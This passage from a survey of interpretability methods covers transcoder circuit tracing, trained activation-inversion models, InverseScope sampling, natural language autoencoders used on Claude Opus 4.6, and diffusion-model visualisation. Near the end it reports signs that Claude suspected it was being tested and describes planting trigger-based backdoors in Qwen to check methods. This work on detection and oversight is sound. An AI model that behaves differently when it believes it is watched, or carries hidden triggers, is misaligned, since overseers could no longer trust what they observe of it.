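Another remedy is to look at how the network computes a latent. *Circuit Insights* does this with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer does to its input instead of reconstructing its activations. Each latent in a transcoder has a direction **e** that it reads and a direction **d** that it writes. An earlier latent contributes

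its activation × (**d** of the earlier latent · **e** of the later one)

to a later latent. The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so computing it requires no data.

The first method, WeightLens, looks for tokens with unusually strong connections to a latent, either directly or through earlier latents. It then runs each token through the model and keeps those that activate the latent. It needs neither a dataset nor a language model to write the description. In a test on Gemma-2-2B, a language model used descriptions of latents to write new text that would activate them, and WeightLens's descriptions worked at least as well as those based on activating examples. But they more often failed to cover other text that also activated the latents.

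WeightLens works only for latents that respond to particular tokens whatever the context. It found descriptions for 59% of the latents in GPT-2 small, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B.

The second method, CircuitLens, accounts for context by tracing which earlier tokens in each activating passage contributed through attention and hiding the rest. It then groups passages that activated the latent through similar parts of the network, and a language model describes each group. One latent activated on many apparently unrelated nouns. The tracing showed that each noun had already been mentioned in the text or was marked with a word such as "the", "this" or "former".

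Using 24 million tokens of text, CircuitLens produced descriptions that were competitive with standard ones based on 2.3 billion tokens, and sometimes better. It still did best with the larger dataset. All the methods scored poorly on whether changing a latent had the effect its description implied. The researchers suggest that other latents carry much of the same information, so changing one alone does little.

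### Training a model to write activating text

Instead of searching separately for each target, researchers can train a network to write activating text. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model with 27 billion parameters. The copy receives a direction **v** in the original model's activation space and writes a text x. Its reward is

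s(**v**, x) = max over tokens t of cos(**v**, **h**ₜ(x)),

where **h**ₜ(x) is the original model's list of activations at token t. This is activation maximisation with most of the work moved into training. The same trained model can then write text for any direction.

The researchers tested it on activations from text it had not seen. A single generated text reached an average cosine of 0.80, and the best of 64 reached 0.87, while the best passage from a 10-million-token scan reached 0.60. The generated texts were also fluent. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation took 280 times as much GPU time as generating 64 texts, although that comparison leaves out training.

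However, ten million tokens is a small scan. In a similar test, each doubling of the dataset raised the scan's score by about 0.025. If that trend continued, a scan of about 2.5 billion tokens would score as well as a single generated text.

The advantage was smaller for latents. The best of eight generated texts activated 89% of the 512 latents, but it beat the strongest passage from the small scan for only 31%. Even 64 attempts failed to activate 6.5% of the latents. Latents for lists and tables were much harder to activate than latents for topics.

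The generated texts also led to worse descriptions, which recognised 38% of new activating passages, compared with 71% for descriptions based on scanned text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this difference to a lack of variety in the generated texts, since the reward favours only the strongest activation. Choosing more varied texts from those already generated did not remove the difference. A better search for the maximum therefore does not necessarily give a better description of the latent.

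### Sampling inputs around one activation

Instead of looking for a maximum, Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, generate many inputs whose activations are close to a given one. If **z** is the given activation and d(x) is the distance between **z** and the activation for input x, the method samples inputs with probability

P(x) ∝ exp(−d(x)²/2ε²),

where ε sets how close they should be. Suppose **z** comes from "John is a doctor", and ε is 0.2. "Mary is a doctor", at a distance of 0.1, gets a weight of 0.88, while "John hates apples", at 0.9, gets 0.00004. If the samples keep the profession but change the name, the activation probably encodes the profession.

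To test such a hypothesis, Luo and colleagues measure how often the samples share a property with the original input and average this over many inputs. They tried it on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should end with "John". The five attention heads that most consistently preserved the recipient's name were ones that earlier research had linked to this task.

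Random sampling would almost never find a close activation, so the researchers trained a generator. On average, 3.5% of its samples were too far away, compared with 10.2% for *InversionView* (2024), an earlier method tested on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The 2025 experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters. The inputs for each task came from a narrow set, so the experiments could reveal only properties that varied within that set. The 2026 ICML version of *InverseScope* extends the method to models of up to 14 billion parameters and to inputs unlike those used in training.

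Each sample of inputs explains only a single activation, so a global explanation has to combine many of them.

### Descriptions of activations at Anthropic

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) also starts from single activations, but describes them in words. One language model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

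The researchers, who work at Anthropic, used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, because the objective does not require words to have their usual meaning. Starting from ordinary summaries helps keep the descriptions readable, but they still contain false details, such as a king who does not appear in the original text. The researchers therefore rely more on general themes and on claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

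### Latents in image generators

Direct activation maximisation is still practical for a modest number of targets. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* applies it to latents in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that turns noise into an image over many steps:

1. Run the model on a dataset and find up to three steps at which the latent is most often active.
2. Generate a starting image while amplifying the latent.
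3. Convert the image into the compressed form that the model works on, and adjust it by gradient ascent for 100 rounds. Penalties keep its values in the normal range.
4. Convert the result back into an image.

The optimisation takes about a minute per latent on one GPU, but finding the active steps takes much more computation. Searching in the compressed form is about ten times faster than adjusting pixels. The starting image was essential, because every search that began with random noise ended in noise.

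Ordinary channels gave images that mixed features such as eyes, paws and feathers, while many latents gave clearer images. One latent repeatedly produced diagonal strokes. The dataset images that activated it showed different subjects but shared a diagonal composition, which would have been hard to notice from those images alone.

The researchers evaluated the images only by eye. They tuned the method on 30 channels and 30 latents by choosing the settings that looked best, and for each latent they picked the better of two versions. Nobody tested whether the images helped people predict activations. *DifFRACT* (2026) instead scans 100,000 prompts on FLUX.1, a newer image generator, and shows the five that activate each selected latent most.

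### How can we tell whether a description is right?

Researchers have no independent record of what a latent means, so they must judge a description by its predictions. The result depends on which predictions they test. For example, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a model to write descriptions that another model could use to produce strongly activating text. For one latent, the description on Neuronpedia mentioned web development and programming in general, and text based on it did not activate the latent. The new description named the programming language Dart, and text based on it produced an activation of 136, well above the previous maximum of 81.

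That is strong evidence that Dart activates the latent, but not that Dart is its only trigger. The method also left much unexplained. On how reliably its descriptions led to activating text, it scored 54 out of 100 in one layer of Gemma-2-27B and only 27 in another. Neuronpedia's standard descriptions scored 38 and 16 in the same layers.

Detection tests more of a latent's behaviour, but usually half the passages in the test activate the latent, far more than in real text. Suppose a description fits 90% of activating passages and 2% of the others, which gives 94% accuracy on such a test. If only one passage in 10,000 activates the latent, as is typical, the description will fit about 200 non-activating passages for every activating one. Paulo and colleagues say that researchers need better ways to choose the non-activating passages.

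Using language models as judges adds another source of error. Human ratings provide a check, but people can also miss a pattern or accept a plausible but wrong description. Claims about what a model "believes" are even harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions suggesting that Claude suspected it was being tested, and these became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. That supports the interpretation, but they acknowledge that they have no ground truth to compare it with.

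Researchers can get a known answer by planting a behaviour in a model. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small additions to Qwen that made it produce certain words after a trigger, then gave their text-writing model the directions involved. When the trigger was a topic, such as Norway or violins, 85% of the generated texts contained the planted words. When it was a three-digit code, only 21% did, and none of the texts named the code. Such tests can reveal clear failures, but a method that passes them may still fail on behaviour that a model learned in ordinary training.
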